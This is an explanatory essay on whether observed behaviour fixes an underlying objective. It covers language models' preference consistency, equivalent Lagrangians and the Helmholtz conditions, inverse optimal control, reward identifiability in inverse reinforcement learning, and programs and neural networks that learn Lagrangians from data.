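∫₀^∞ exp(−s Σⱼ e^((uⱼ − u₁)/τ)) ds = e^(u₁/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum includes option 1 itself. This is the Gibbs distribution, with utility in place of negative energy. Someone who picks tea over coffee three times out of four has a utility gap of 1.10τ. Utility differences now mean something, but only in units of noise, and only if the noise really has this form.

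As with molecules, one set of frequencies cannot test the formula. In the model, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the utilities of those two options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The model can therefore fail when the available options change. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city paints some buses blue, the model predicts that a third will drive, a third will take red buses and a third will take blue ones. Commuters who don't care about the colour would still split evenly between cars and buses.

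### Language models as subjects

A large language model, a program trained to predict text, chooses each next word or word fragment exactly by the logit formula, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows. The user can set the noise level, called temperature, so an economist can know its value, whereas for people there is no independent way to measure it. But the formula holds within one prompt, and the scores may change in another.

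Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. When one investment had a higher return and lower risk, all twelve preferred it, and their pairwise rankings rarely formed cycles. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the others often changed the relative odds of choosing the first two. On an index where 1 means perfect independence of irrelevant alternatives, the models scored from 0.12 to 0.92.

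GARP tests of language models began with Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 25 budget problems at a time. In each problem it divided 100 points between two risky assets, money now and later, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Its average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people given the same problems. The test was demanding, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

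The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from these choices were oddly similar across the four settings. The weight on one item relative to the other was between 0.501 and 0.512, and the parameter for the curvature of utility was between 0.47 and 0.52. GPT-3.5 therefore treated meat and tomatoes almost exactly as it treated its own money and a stranger's. If both parameters were exactly one half, GPT-3.5 would be maximising √x + √y by dividing the points in proportion to how many units of each item a point buys. The prompt stated those quantities, so a program with no tastes could follow this rule and satisfy GARP perfectly. The estimates do not prove that GPT-3.5 followed this rule, but they make its score weak evidence of preferences.

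When Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the model's average index fell to between 0.70 and 0.90. People's scores fell too, but by less. Offering eleven fixed options instead of a free division also lowered the scores. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that fixed options no longer lowered the scores of two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Smaller models were still sensitive to how the problems were presented. For example, putting all 25 problems in one prompt cut Qwen2.5-7B's index for risky choices from 0.980 to 0.739.

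Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions, but the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the contradictions in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers over all the sets gave four of the five models a tidy ranking, but these rankings matched none of those from individual sets.

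Buchanan and Foster also combined each menu with its mirror image before checking for cycles, so their high scores describe an average over the two orders rather than the answers a user would get from either order. However, Wasson and colleagues read each model's first word before it could reason, and models may answer more consistently when they can reason first.

The sharpest dispute concerns a 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have increasingly coherent preferences, which a utility function can represent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. An approximate fit is easy, but the shopper with the swapped baskets shows that an exact fit is not always possible. For their test, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers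 each version to the one below it should also choose the better version over any unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses the worse one.

In direct comparisons, models agreed with the intended order 97% of the time. When outcomes were compared with unrelated ones, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose without a dip. The test is strict, since one small reversal fails the whole sequence, and a steadily rising curve still fitted the results closely. The models clearly responded to how desirable an outcome was, but not reliably enough to yield a complete ranking. Larger models did not consistently do better, as GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Allowing the models to reason raised the share of sequences without a dip from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 80% to 71% for GLM-4.5.

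Andrews proposes using such tests in training as well as in evaluation, by penalising a model for inconsistent choices. If the violations fell to zero, the theorems would guarantee that some objective explains the choices the model made, but Andrews warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible beliefs and aims.

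## If behaviour is optimal, do the data fix the objective?

Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function explains consistent purchases, but usually many others do too. In physics and engineering, as in economics, even complete knowledge of how something behaves does not fix its objective unless we add assumptions.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless because the rival objectives predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, as when energy is measured from a different zero. Other objectives, like the two explanations of the tall can, make the same predictions only while circumstances stay the same. When the decision-maker may be making mistakes, almost any objective can fit the data if we assume the right mistakes.

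### Lagrangians that give the same motion

Multiplying a Lagrangian by a constant multiplies the action of every path by the same number, so the same paths remain stationary. Adding the rate of change of a function of position and time also leaves the stationary paths unchanged, because it changes the action by the function's value at the end of the path minus its value at the start, and all the paths being compared share both ends.

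For the thrown ball, L = ½mẏ² − mgy, where y is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Adding the rate of change of mgty gives

L = ½mẏ² + mgtẏ,

which contains no potential energy at all. Its Euler–Lagrange equation keeps mẏ + mgt constant, so the ball still accelerates downwards at g. Quantum mechanics does not separate these two Lagrangians either, because the added term turns the arrows of all paths between two given points through the same angle. It does fix the scale, since doubling L has the same effect as halving ħ, and an electron would then spread out less behind an obstacle.

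Some equivalent Lagrangians differ more deeply. Take two identical weights on separate springs, with unit masses and displacements x and y. The usual Lagrangian is

L = ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½ω²(x² + y²),

where ω is 2π divided by the period. Now try

L = ẋẏ − ω²xy.

Varying x gives ÿ = −ω²y, and varying y gives ẍ = −ω²x. These are the correct equations, although each weight's equation comes from varying the other's position. Multiplying by a constant or adding a total time derivative does not turn one Lagrangian into the other. Their energies also differ, since the conserved quantity for the mixed Lagrangian, ẋẏ + ω²xy, can be negative. A program that fits a Lagrangian to recorded motion can therefore predict the motion well and still get the Lagrangian's terms wrong.

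The disagreement matters once someone joins the weights with a third spring of stiffness κ. The natural way to include the spring is to subtract its energy, ½κ(x − y)², from the Lagrangian. The usual Lagrangian then correctly predicts that the spring pulls the weights together, but the mixed one predicts that it pushes them apart. Adding the energy instead corrects the mixed Lagrangian's prediction, but a physicist could not have learned this from the earlier motion.

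### Which motions have a Lagrangian?

Suppose we know two accelerations, ẍ = F and ÿ = G, and want a Lagrangian that produces them. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz gave his name to the conditions for this. They concern the second derivatives of L with respect to the velocities, which behave like masses:

a = ∂²L/∂ẋ², b = ∂²L/∂ẋ∂ẏ, c = ∂²L/∂ẏ².

If F and G depend only on the positions, a, b and c must stay constant during every motion and satisfy

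a ∂F/∂y + b ∂G/∂y = b ∂F/∂x + c ∂G/∂x.

The functions a, b and c must also satisfy consistency conditions on how they vary with velocity, and ac must differ from b², since otherwise L would not determine the accelerations. With ordinary unit masses, a = c = 1 and b = 0, and the equation becomes ∂F/∂y = ∂G/∂x, the usual test for a force that comes from a potential energy. *A Brief Review of Helmholtz Conditions* (2016) shows that the conditions are sufficient, so a Lagrangian exists whenever some a, b and c satisfy them.

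For two separate weights with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, the equation reduces to ω₂²b = ω₁²b. If the frequencies are equal, b can take any value, which is why the mixed Lagrangian works. If one spring is slightly stiffer, b must be zero and the mixed Lagrangian fails. The equation still leaves a and c free, so the motion of weights that never interact does not determine how heavily each counts in L.

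The mathematician Jesse Douglas worked out the full answer for pairs of equations in 1941. A single equation of motion always has a Lagrangian, and in fact a large family of them. A particle moving along a line with no force on it, for example, makes the action stationary for L = ½ẋ² and also for L = e^ẋ. For pairs, mathematicians had assumed that most have no Lagrangian, but Douglas, in *Solution of the Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations*, noted that nobody had yet proved this of a single example. One of the examples that Douglas supplied is

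ẍ = x² + y², ÿ = x.

The equation above becomes 2ya = 2xb + c. Since a, b and c stay constant during the motion, differentiating with respect to time once gives ẏa = ẋb, and twice gives xa = (x² + y²)b. For almost all positions and velocities, both hold only if a and b are zero, and then c is zero too, so the system has no Lagrangian. The similar pair ẍ = y², ÿ = x² has exactly one, ẋẏ + ⅓x³ + ⅓y³, apart from a constant factor and an added total time derivative.

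Friction makes the acceleration F depend on velocity, so the "masses" a have to change along the motion. For one variable the condition is da/dt = −a ∂F/∂ẋ, which for a damped spring becomes da/dt = (γ/m)a. If a does not depend on velocity, it must be a constant times e^(γt/m), the growing factor that the damped spring's Lagrangian needed. Bauer's theorem covers the case in which a is constant, which is possible only if γ is zero. If a may depend on velocity, L need not depend explicitly on time. For a particle that moves forwards and slows down through friction alone, L = ẋ ln ẋ − (γ/m)x gives the right motion, although it is not kinetic minus potential energy.

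### Which controllers minimise a cost?

Control engineers ask a similar question about machines. A linear controller sets its output as a weighted sum of measured quantities, such as position and speed. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether every such controller that keeps a system stable minimises some meaningful cost. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), he found that some do not, and worked out which ones do.

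Consider a trolley of unit mass at a distance x from its target, moving at velocity v. The controller pushes with a force u = −k₁x − k₂v. Suppose it was designed to minimise the total over time of

q₁x² + q₂v² + u²,

where q₁ and q₂ are penalties for being off target and for moving. The standard solution is k₁ = √q₁ and k₂ = √(q₂ + 2k₁). Working backwards gives

q₁ = k₁², q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁.

Any positive k₁ and k₂ bring the trolley to rest at the target. But if k₂² is less than 2k₁, then q₂ is negative, and the cost rewards speed. When k₂² equals 2k₁, a trolley released from rest overshoots the target by about 4% of its starting distance. So a controller that overshoots by more than this does not minimise any cost of this form with non-negative penalties. Kalman's general condition for single-input systems is that feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

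If penalties can be negative, every stable controller of this trolley is optimal for some cost function, among the controllers that bring it to rest. Kalman's question therefore has an interesting answer only because he restricted the allowed cost functions.

For a controller that passes the test, the cost is unique apart from its overall scale and any added multiple of xv that keeps the penalty from going negative. Over the whole journey, xv integrates to −½x₀², where x₀ is the starting distance, so no controller can affect it. Adding a multiple of xv is therefore like adding a total time derivative to a Lagrangian.

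### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with decisions that affect later ones. At each step a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with known probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

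If every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal and the reward is consistent with any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can also explain any behaviour with a reward that is positive for the actions the person took and zero for all others.

Ruling out these two by hand would not solve the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing the best policy. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

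[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state, which no policy can change. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant, may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Within one known environment, many further changes may be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.

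Suppose a worker chooses each year whether to live in North or South, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 0 in North and 10 in South. Shaping then adds a grant of 9 for moving to South, a tax of 1 for each further year there and a fee of 10 for leaving. The grant works like a fair loan. If the worker stays in South, the taxes start a year after the grant and are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 at the time of the move, which cancels the grant. If the worker leaves after one year, the fee is also worth 9 at the time of the move. The worker will therefore behave the same way with or without the scheme.

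Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequencies show by how much one action beats another. Suppose the worker follows the logit model with noise level λ, counting future rewards as well as immediate ones. If π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards that fit are exactly

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E means the average over possible next states and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, under which v(s) is the value of being in state s. The worker's four rewards, for staying or moving from each town, therefore leave two numbers free, because the data supply only two frequencies.

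The noise can be explained in two ways. Economists usually attribute it to temporary changes in taste that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers often assume that the person gains something from varying their actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching assumptions the two models give the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions, so no record of choices can distinguish them.

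### When the decision-maker may be irrational

All these results assume that the person pursues the goal well, or with noise of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

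Someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes more than health, or may want to stop but lack the self-control. Any reward fits any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) that produces that behaviour from that reward. Watching the person in more situations does not necessarily help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

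Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour, because each adds only a few lines to the program that produces it. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In the second, they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. In the third, they want the opposite and always fail.

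Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible goal-planner pair gives another pair that also fits the behaviour and is about equally simple. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who wants to be healthy and mostly acts accordingly from someone who wants to be ill and mostly acts against that wish.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational, sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

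Critics have replied that human behaviour is complex too, so the complexity of the sensible pair proves little. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might well work by representing goals and habits of reasoning. This is a good objection to the informal claim, but at best it shows that the sensible pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, and it doesn't rule out the reversed pair.

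Another reply is that physicists can also invent endless theories with identical predictions, and this doesn't worry them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, answers that the choice between such theories makes no practical difference to a physicist, who can use either, but the choice does matter with preferences. Anyone who wants to help the smoker has to decide between offering cigarettes and offering treatment, and two pairs that predict the same smoking lead to opposite decisions.

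People often agree when they judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Assuming that people usually act in ways that further their goals is enough to rule out the reversed pair, but not to decide what the smoker wants. Whether a person has a single goal is a separate question.

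### What narrows the choice

If we can assume that people choose well apart from noise of a known form, observing them in varied circumstances helps a great deal in identifying their objective. Suppose the worker with γ = 0.9 chooses each town half the time. The two towns may be equally good, or the loan scheme may be in force. Now suppose a second worker has the same rewards but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. For this worker, the future taxes have a present value of only 1, against a grant of 9. At a noise level of 1, the second worker will choose each town half the time if the towns are equally good, but South 98% of the time under the loan scheme.

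Cao and colleagues proved that two such decision-makers are generally enough. If they share a reward function but have sufficiently different discount factors or environments, their policies fix the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of the condition. The method fails if shaping the reward with some potential in the first environment gives the same altered reward as shaping it with another potential in the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments.

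The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and errors in them matter much more when the decision-makers differ only slightly. If the second worker's discount factor were 0.89, the loan scheme would raise the share choosing South only from 50% to 52.5%. It would take about 1,600 choices for that difference to reach two standard errors. The method also assumes that the two workers want the same things. This assumption is partly testable, because their choices give four frequencies, while the reward has only three unknown numbers once we ignore the constant.

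A known deadline can serve the same purpose as the second worker. If the first worker retires at the end of the year, there are no more taxes to pay, and under the loan scheme the worker will take the grant and move to South 99.99% of the time. A similar result holds for controllers that run for a fixed time. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that the controlled system's response at each step uniquely determines the penalty on its state, provided there are at least two more time points than state variables.

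Changing the constraints can also distinguish between objectives. With plenty of oxygen, a cell that maximises its total ATP and one that maximises ATP per unit of glucose both respire all the glucose they take up. When oxygen is short, the first ferments the glucose it cannot respire, while the second does not ferment.

A constraint that never changes can hide part of the objective. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego, 2026) studies a particle that moves freely except that its velocity in one direction must be a multiple of its velocity in another, with the multiple depending on its position. The paper gives an extra force, similar to a magnetic one, that would change the particle's motion without the constraint but has no effect with it, so an observer who sees only the constrained motion cannot detect the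 force.

Experimenters can also intervene directly, as with the third spring or the exoskeletons, or measure a quantity for which the rival objectives imply different values, as Fizeau and Foucault did with the speed of light.

Where no experiment is possible, we have to rely on prior knowledge to choose the Lagrangian. Prince and colleagues show that a free particle has only one Lagrangian, up to an added rate of change, if we require L to be the ordinary kinetic energy minus a potential energy, plus terms proportional to velocity. Montesinos, Gonzalez and Meza (2026), in *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians*, build required symmetries into the search. For instance, requiring that L stay the same when we rotate the x and y axes would exclude the mixed Lagrangian of the two weights.

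For decisions, economists usually assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang describes the standard example, a model of when to replace a bus engine, which takes the cost of a new engine as given. The remaining rewards then follow uniquely from the policy, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. Machine learning researchers have instead tried to separate the reward from the potential by training one program to tell a person's behaviour from another program's imitation. Kang shows that this works only if the reward depends on the state alone, the outcome of each action is certain, the possible moves link the states together in the right way, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

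Kang calls the economists' assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which choices the model can fit, but the assumption can still be false. Suppose the loan scheme is in force, so that staying in South costs the worker 1 a year, and an economist assumes that staying costs nothing in either town. The model will fit the patient worker's choices perfectly, but it will predict that the impatient worker chooses South half the time, when the true figure is 98%.

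## Can a program find a Lagrangian from observed motion?

The conditions of Helmholtz and Douglas apply to known equations of motion. An experimenter usually has only measurements, such as a pendulum's position every hundredth of a second. To recover a Lagrangian from these measurements, a program has to find a function L for which the recorded motion makes the action stationary, and reject the many useless functions that also meet this condition.

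In a well-known early attempt in 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used genetic programming, in which a program repeatedly keeps the formulas that best fit experimental data, alters them at random and swaps parts between them. Their program looked for formulas whose value stays constant during the motion, such as the formula for energy. A Lagrangian's value usually changes. When a weight bounces on a spring without friction, the energy T + V keeps its starting value E, while the Lagrangian T − V oscillates between E and −E.

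Schmidt and Lipson nevertheless said at first that their method could find Lagrangians. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, report that Hillar and Sommer argued in 2012 that the method could find only Lagrangians of a very particular and trivial form. Schmidt and Lipson left the claim out of a later paper on the same work. Hillar and Sommer also suggested scoring formulas with the Euler–Lagrange equation. They did not use the idea to find Lagrangians from data, but Hills and colleagues later did.

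### Scoring a candidate

Their program takes a candidate L and works out both sides of the Euler–Lagrange equation at every recorded moment. It then squares the differences and adds them up over all moments and all coordinates q:

EL = Σ [d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q]².

Suppose a weight on a spring has acceleration ẍ = −4x, and the candidate Lagrangian is L = c₁ẋ² + c₂x². The two sides of the Euler–Lagrange equation, d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) and ∂L/∂x, are then −8c₁x and 2c₂x, so they are equal when c₂ = −4c₁. Setting c₁ = ½ gives L = ½ẋ² − 2x², the textbook Lagrangian for a unit mass.

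But c₁ = c₂ = 0 also makes EL zero, and any formula with tiny enough coefficients comes close. Hills and colleagues therefore compute a second sum, N, by squaring the two sides separately before adding them. The search favours formulas with N close to one. This excludes no law of motion, because multiplying L by a nonzero constant leaves the equations of motion unchanged.

A less obvious problem is a formula such as L = x²ẋ. Both sides of its equation equal 2xẋ for any motion, because this L is the rate of change of x³/3. To exclude these formulas, the program also scores each candidate on a control trajectory that the system does not follow, in which every coordinate changes at a steady 0.1 per unit of time. A useful Lagrangian should fit the data but not the control. The textbook Lagrangian for the spring does not fit the control, because the two sides of its equation are 0 and −4x. The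 control has to be a motion that the system could not perform, so this one would wrongly count against the Lagrangian of a free particle, which can move at constant velocity.

If C is the value of EL on the control trajectory, the complete score is

S = U(N) · U(C) · (EL + ε)/(C + ε), with U(z) = [ln(z + ε)]² + 1,

where ε is a tiny number, usually 10⁻¹⁰, and a low S is good. U equals 1 when z is 1 and rises to 6.3 when z is ten times too large or too small. Without the factor U(C), the program could lower the fraction by choosing formulas that failed the control ever more badly. Hills and colleagues admit that this arrangement is "somewhat ad hoc" and that they tried many others.

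The candidate Lagrangians are polynomials in the positions and velocities. For one coordinate, the program starts with the terms ẋ², x and x², and adjusts their coefficients until S stops falling. It then derives the equation of motion, runs it from the first recorded position and velocity, and compares the result with the data. If they don't match, it tries a larger polynomial. It stops at the first one that works, which favours short formulas.

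### Five simulated systems

Hills and colleagues simulated five systems and gave the program the first part of each record. It accurately predicted the rest in all five cases. They then tried the program's formulas on motions with other starting points.

| System | Terms in final polynomial | Search time (seconds) | Accurate from other starting points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 10 | 4.5 | Yes |
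| Simple pendulum | 5 | 0.5 | No |
| Two masses joined by springs | 10 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Double pendulum | 43 | 460 | No |
| Penning ion trap | 21 | 6.2 | Yes |

The Duffing oscillator is a weight on a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. After trying seven polynomials, the program settled on

L = 0.20ẋ² − 0.30x² + 0.14x⁴,

with all other coefficients below 10⁻⁵. Apart from the overall scale, the coefficients were correct to six decimal places. The corresponding equation of motion is ẍ = −1.5x + 1.4x³.

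The limit on the polynomial's size helped here by excluding another Lagrangian for the same motion. For a unit mass with potential energy V, the function ẋ⁴/12 + Vẋ² − V² also works, because its Euler–Lagrange equation is F = ma multiplied by twice the energy. For this oscillator, this function contains x⁸, and the program only considered powers up to the fourth.

A pendulum's Lagrangian contains the cosine of its angle, which no finite polynomial can match exactly. Leaving out two terms that made no practical difference, the program's answer, multiplied by 100, was

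L = −3.0ẋ² + 8.6x² − 0.41x²ẋ².

The negative kinetic term is harmless, because the overall sign of L does not matter. The small last term partly makes up for the missing cosine, but only for swings about as wide as the one in the data. When Hills and colleagues supplied swings of several widths, the program needed ten terms, and its predictions were then good at widths that were not in the data.

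They also tried genetic programming with formulas that could include sines and cosines. It found 0.25θ̇² + 2.0 cos θ, the textbook form. However, the search often took many hours, and it never produced a result for the double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another).

Hills and colleagues conclude that the program finds "the underlying physical truth" when its predictions hold from every starting point. This goes too far for the two masses joined by springs. If the masses are equal and the springs to the walls are alike, the sum s and the difference d of the displacements oscillate independently, at different frequencies ω₁ and ω₂. Then

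L = α(ṡ² − ω₁²s²) + β(ḋ² − ω₂²d²)

gives the correct motion for any non-zero α and β, although only α = β gives kinetic minus potential energy. The ten-term polynomial can represent all of these functions, and nothing in the score favours the textbook one.

### Lagrangian neural networks

For the double pendulum, the method of Hills and colleagues needed 43 terms and nearly eight minutes, and they say that it scales poorly. A neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, can approximate almost any smooth L without a list of terms. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues trained such networks on positions, velocities and accelerations in *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020).

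They could not write out the Euler–Lagrange equation by hand, because a network has no short formula, but a computer can differentiate a network's output exactly. By the chain rule, the equation becomes Mq̈ + Bq̇ = ∂L/∂q, where M is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to pairs of velocities, and B contains the mixed derivatives with respect to a velocity and a position. Inverting M gives the accelerations:

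q̈ = M⁻¹(∂L/∂q − Bq̇).

For the polynomial pendulum above, M is −6.0 − 0.82x². When x = 0.5 and ẋ = 1, M is −6.2, ∂L/∂x is 8.19 and B is −0.82, so the predicted acceleration is (8.19 + 0.82)/(−6.2), or −1.45. Training compares such predictions with the true accelerations and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The overall scale and sign of L cancel in the division, so the program needs no equivalent of N.

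Cranmer and colleagues trained a Lagrangian network and a plain network, which predicts accelerations directly, on 600,000 simulated random states of a double pendulum. Their average errors were similar, at 0.073 and 0.074. They then ran both networks forwards for 100 steps from 40 random starting points. The average energy error was 8% of the maximum potential energy for the plain network and 0.4% for the Lagrangian network.

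The difference comes largely from the design. If L does not change with time, the quantity q̇·∂L/∂q̇ − L is constant during the motion. Cranmer and colleagues gave the network positions and velocities but not the time, so the motions it predicts conserve an energy of their own, apart from numerical error. If the network has learned L well, this energy is close to the real one. A plain network has no such conserved quantity, and its small errors accumulate.

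Cranmer and colleagues also compared their Lagrangian network with one that learns the Hamiltonian, which is the energy as a function of position and momentum. For a particle moving near the speed of light, momentum is not proportional to velocity. The Hamiltonian network failed when they gave it velocities and worked when they gave it the correct momenta, while the Lagrangian network worked with velocities alone.

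Inverting M during training causes trouble when M is nearly singular, because a small error in L then becomes a much larger error in acceleration. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin reduced the problem in *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) by penalising any L for which M has negative eigenvalues, meaning that kinetic energy would fall as some velocity rises. On the double pendulum, two of four training runs failed without the penalty. With the penalty, the average error on new data was 96.6% lower.

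The penalty also rules out some equivalent Lagrangians, such as the mixed Lagrangian of two separate weights, ẋẏ − ω²xy, for which the eigenvalues of M are 1 and −1. It would still allow the functions above with unequal α and β if both numbers are positive. On the double pendulum, the network's L closely matched the textbook one, apart from scale. The coupling between the two arms probably allows fewer equivalent Lagrangians than independent oscillations do.

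Hamzaogullari and Ozakin then tested their method on a triple pendulum. Three of the four test motions were chaotic, and in these the predictions soon diverged from the true motion, as even two accurate solutions of the exact equations do. In the fourth, the energy stayed within 0.58% on average.

### Getting a formula from noisy positions

Most of these tests supplied the accelerations, which laboratories rarely measure directly. Calculating them from positions magnifies measurement errors. If each position is uncertain by a millimetre and the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, an acceleration calculated from three successive readings is uncertain by about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration due to gravity.

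Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiable Sparse Identification of Lagrangian Dynamics*, try to find a readable formula for the Lagrangian L from noisy position readings. They fit a smooth curve made of cubic pieces to the positions and differentiate the curve instead of the raw readings. At the same time, they fit L as a weighted sum of terms from a prepared list, repeatedly deleting terms with small weights. A penalty on the curve's second derivative stops it from bending to follow the noise. Without the penalty, the curve passed closer to the readings, but its accelerations were badly wrong and the error in the double pendulum's coefficients rose from about 1% to 59%.

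They tested seven simulated systems, including several kinds of pendulum, some with springs or magnets. With 10% noise, the method found exactly the right terms in five of them. The coefficients were less reliable, with errors in those five systems ranging from 3% for one pendulum to 41% for a pendulum that could swing in any direction. An earlier method of the same type, xL-SINDy, also chose the right terms for the double pendulum with this much noise, but its coefficients were off by 73%, compared with 22% for the new method.

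Zhang and Sun gave the program a lot of help. They chose the list of terms for each system and avoided redundant pairs such as sin²θ and cos²θ. For three systems they also supplied the external force driving the motion, which fixes the scale of L because doubling L would require doubling the force. For the other four they supplied one correct term of L and set its coefficient to one. A known term excludes the zero solution and the formulas that fit every motion, so this method does not need a control trajectory. But an experimenter studying a new system may not know such a term.

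### Orbits around a black hole

In general relativity, a freely falling body follows a path that makes an action stationary. This action depends on the geometry of spacetime, and M is the metric, the table of numbers that describes that geometry. Learning the right L from orbits would therefore also give the shape of spacetime. Because time is one of the coordinates, M should have exactly one negative eigenvalue, and Hamzaogullari and Ozakin changed their penalty to match. Their network then predicted short paths accurately in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that theorists often study.

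In *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Caglar, Kalabalik and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a non-rotating black hole. They trained the network on 120,000 simulated states at distances of 50 to 300, in units where the black hole's surface is at 2. Over eight test orbits, the network reproduced the slow turning of elliptical orbits and the slowing of clocks near the black hole. Energy and angular momentum stayed correct to within a few per cent, although an almost circular orbit gradually became less circular.

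The learned L was still wrong. The true L contains only products of two velocities, with coefficients that depend on distance. The learned L had an extra term that remained when all velocities were zero. It also depended slightly on the angle around the black hole, although the black hole looks the same from every side. M had non-zero entries where the metric has zeros.

Part of the reason is that Caglar and colleagues rescaled positions and velocities independently, which made the training work because distances were in the hundreds and angular velocities in the thousandths. A rescaled velocity is then no longer the rate of change of the rescaled position, so the network's function is not strictly a Lagrangian for the orbits, even though it gives the right accelerations. They also point out that allowing L to contain only products of two velocities could remove the ambiguity, since the orbits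 would then determine L up to a constant factor.

A low training error was also a poor guide to success. The error fell furthest for the network trained on randomly chosen states, most of which were not on closed orbits, but that network predicted the test orbits worst.

### Systems with friction

Hills and colleagues warn that their program cannot model systems that lose energy. The networks described so far have the same limitation because they conserve energy by design. One remedy is to learn the friction separately. Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026), in *PHAST*, describe a system by its potential energy, its masses and a damping term that can only remove energy. Their program is given only positions and estimates the velocities. In thirteen simulated tests, including pendulums, electrical circuits and predator-prey systems, it gave the best long-range forecasts of the methods compared.

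Bhardwaj and Bajaj judged the recovered physics separately from the forecasts. One test was a pendulum in a wind, with damping that depends on the pendulum's angle. They scored the recovered damping on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When they supplied the potential and the mass, the score was 0.996.

In another version, Bhardwaj and Bajaj supplied only the form of the potential, and the results depended on a cap on the strength of the damping. With the best cap, the damping score was 0.47 and the forecast error was 0.175. Without a cap, the forecast error fell slightly to 0.162, but the damping score fell to −41, because the program had used friction that did not exist to compensate for mistakes elsewhere in its model. In their main tests, they set the cap from the true size of the variation in damping, which a user would have to know already.

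### Accurate motion with the wrong masses

Bhardwaj and Bajaj also studied a frictionless double pendulum. When they supplied the potential, the average error in the recovered mass matrix was 0.011. When the program had to learn the potential as well, the error was 2.37 and the slope of the potential was also wrong, but the predicted motion was still accurate. The researchers attribute these errors to equivalent Lagrangians, which produce the same motion.

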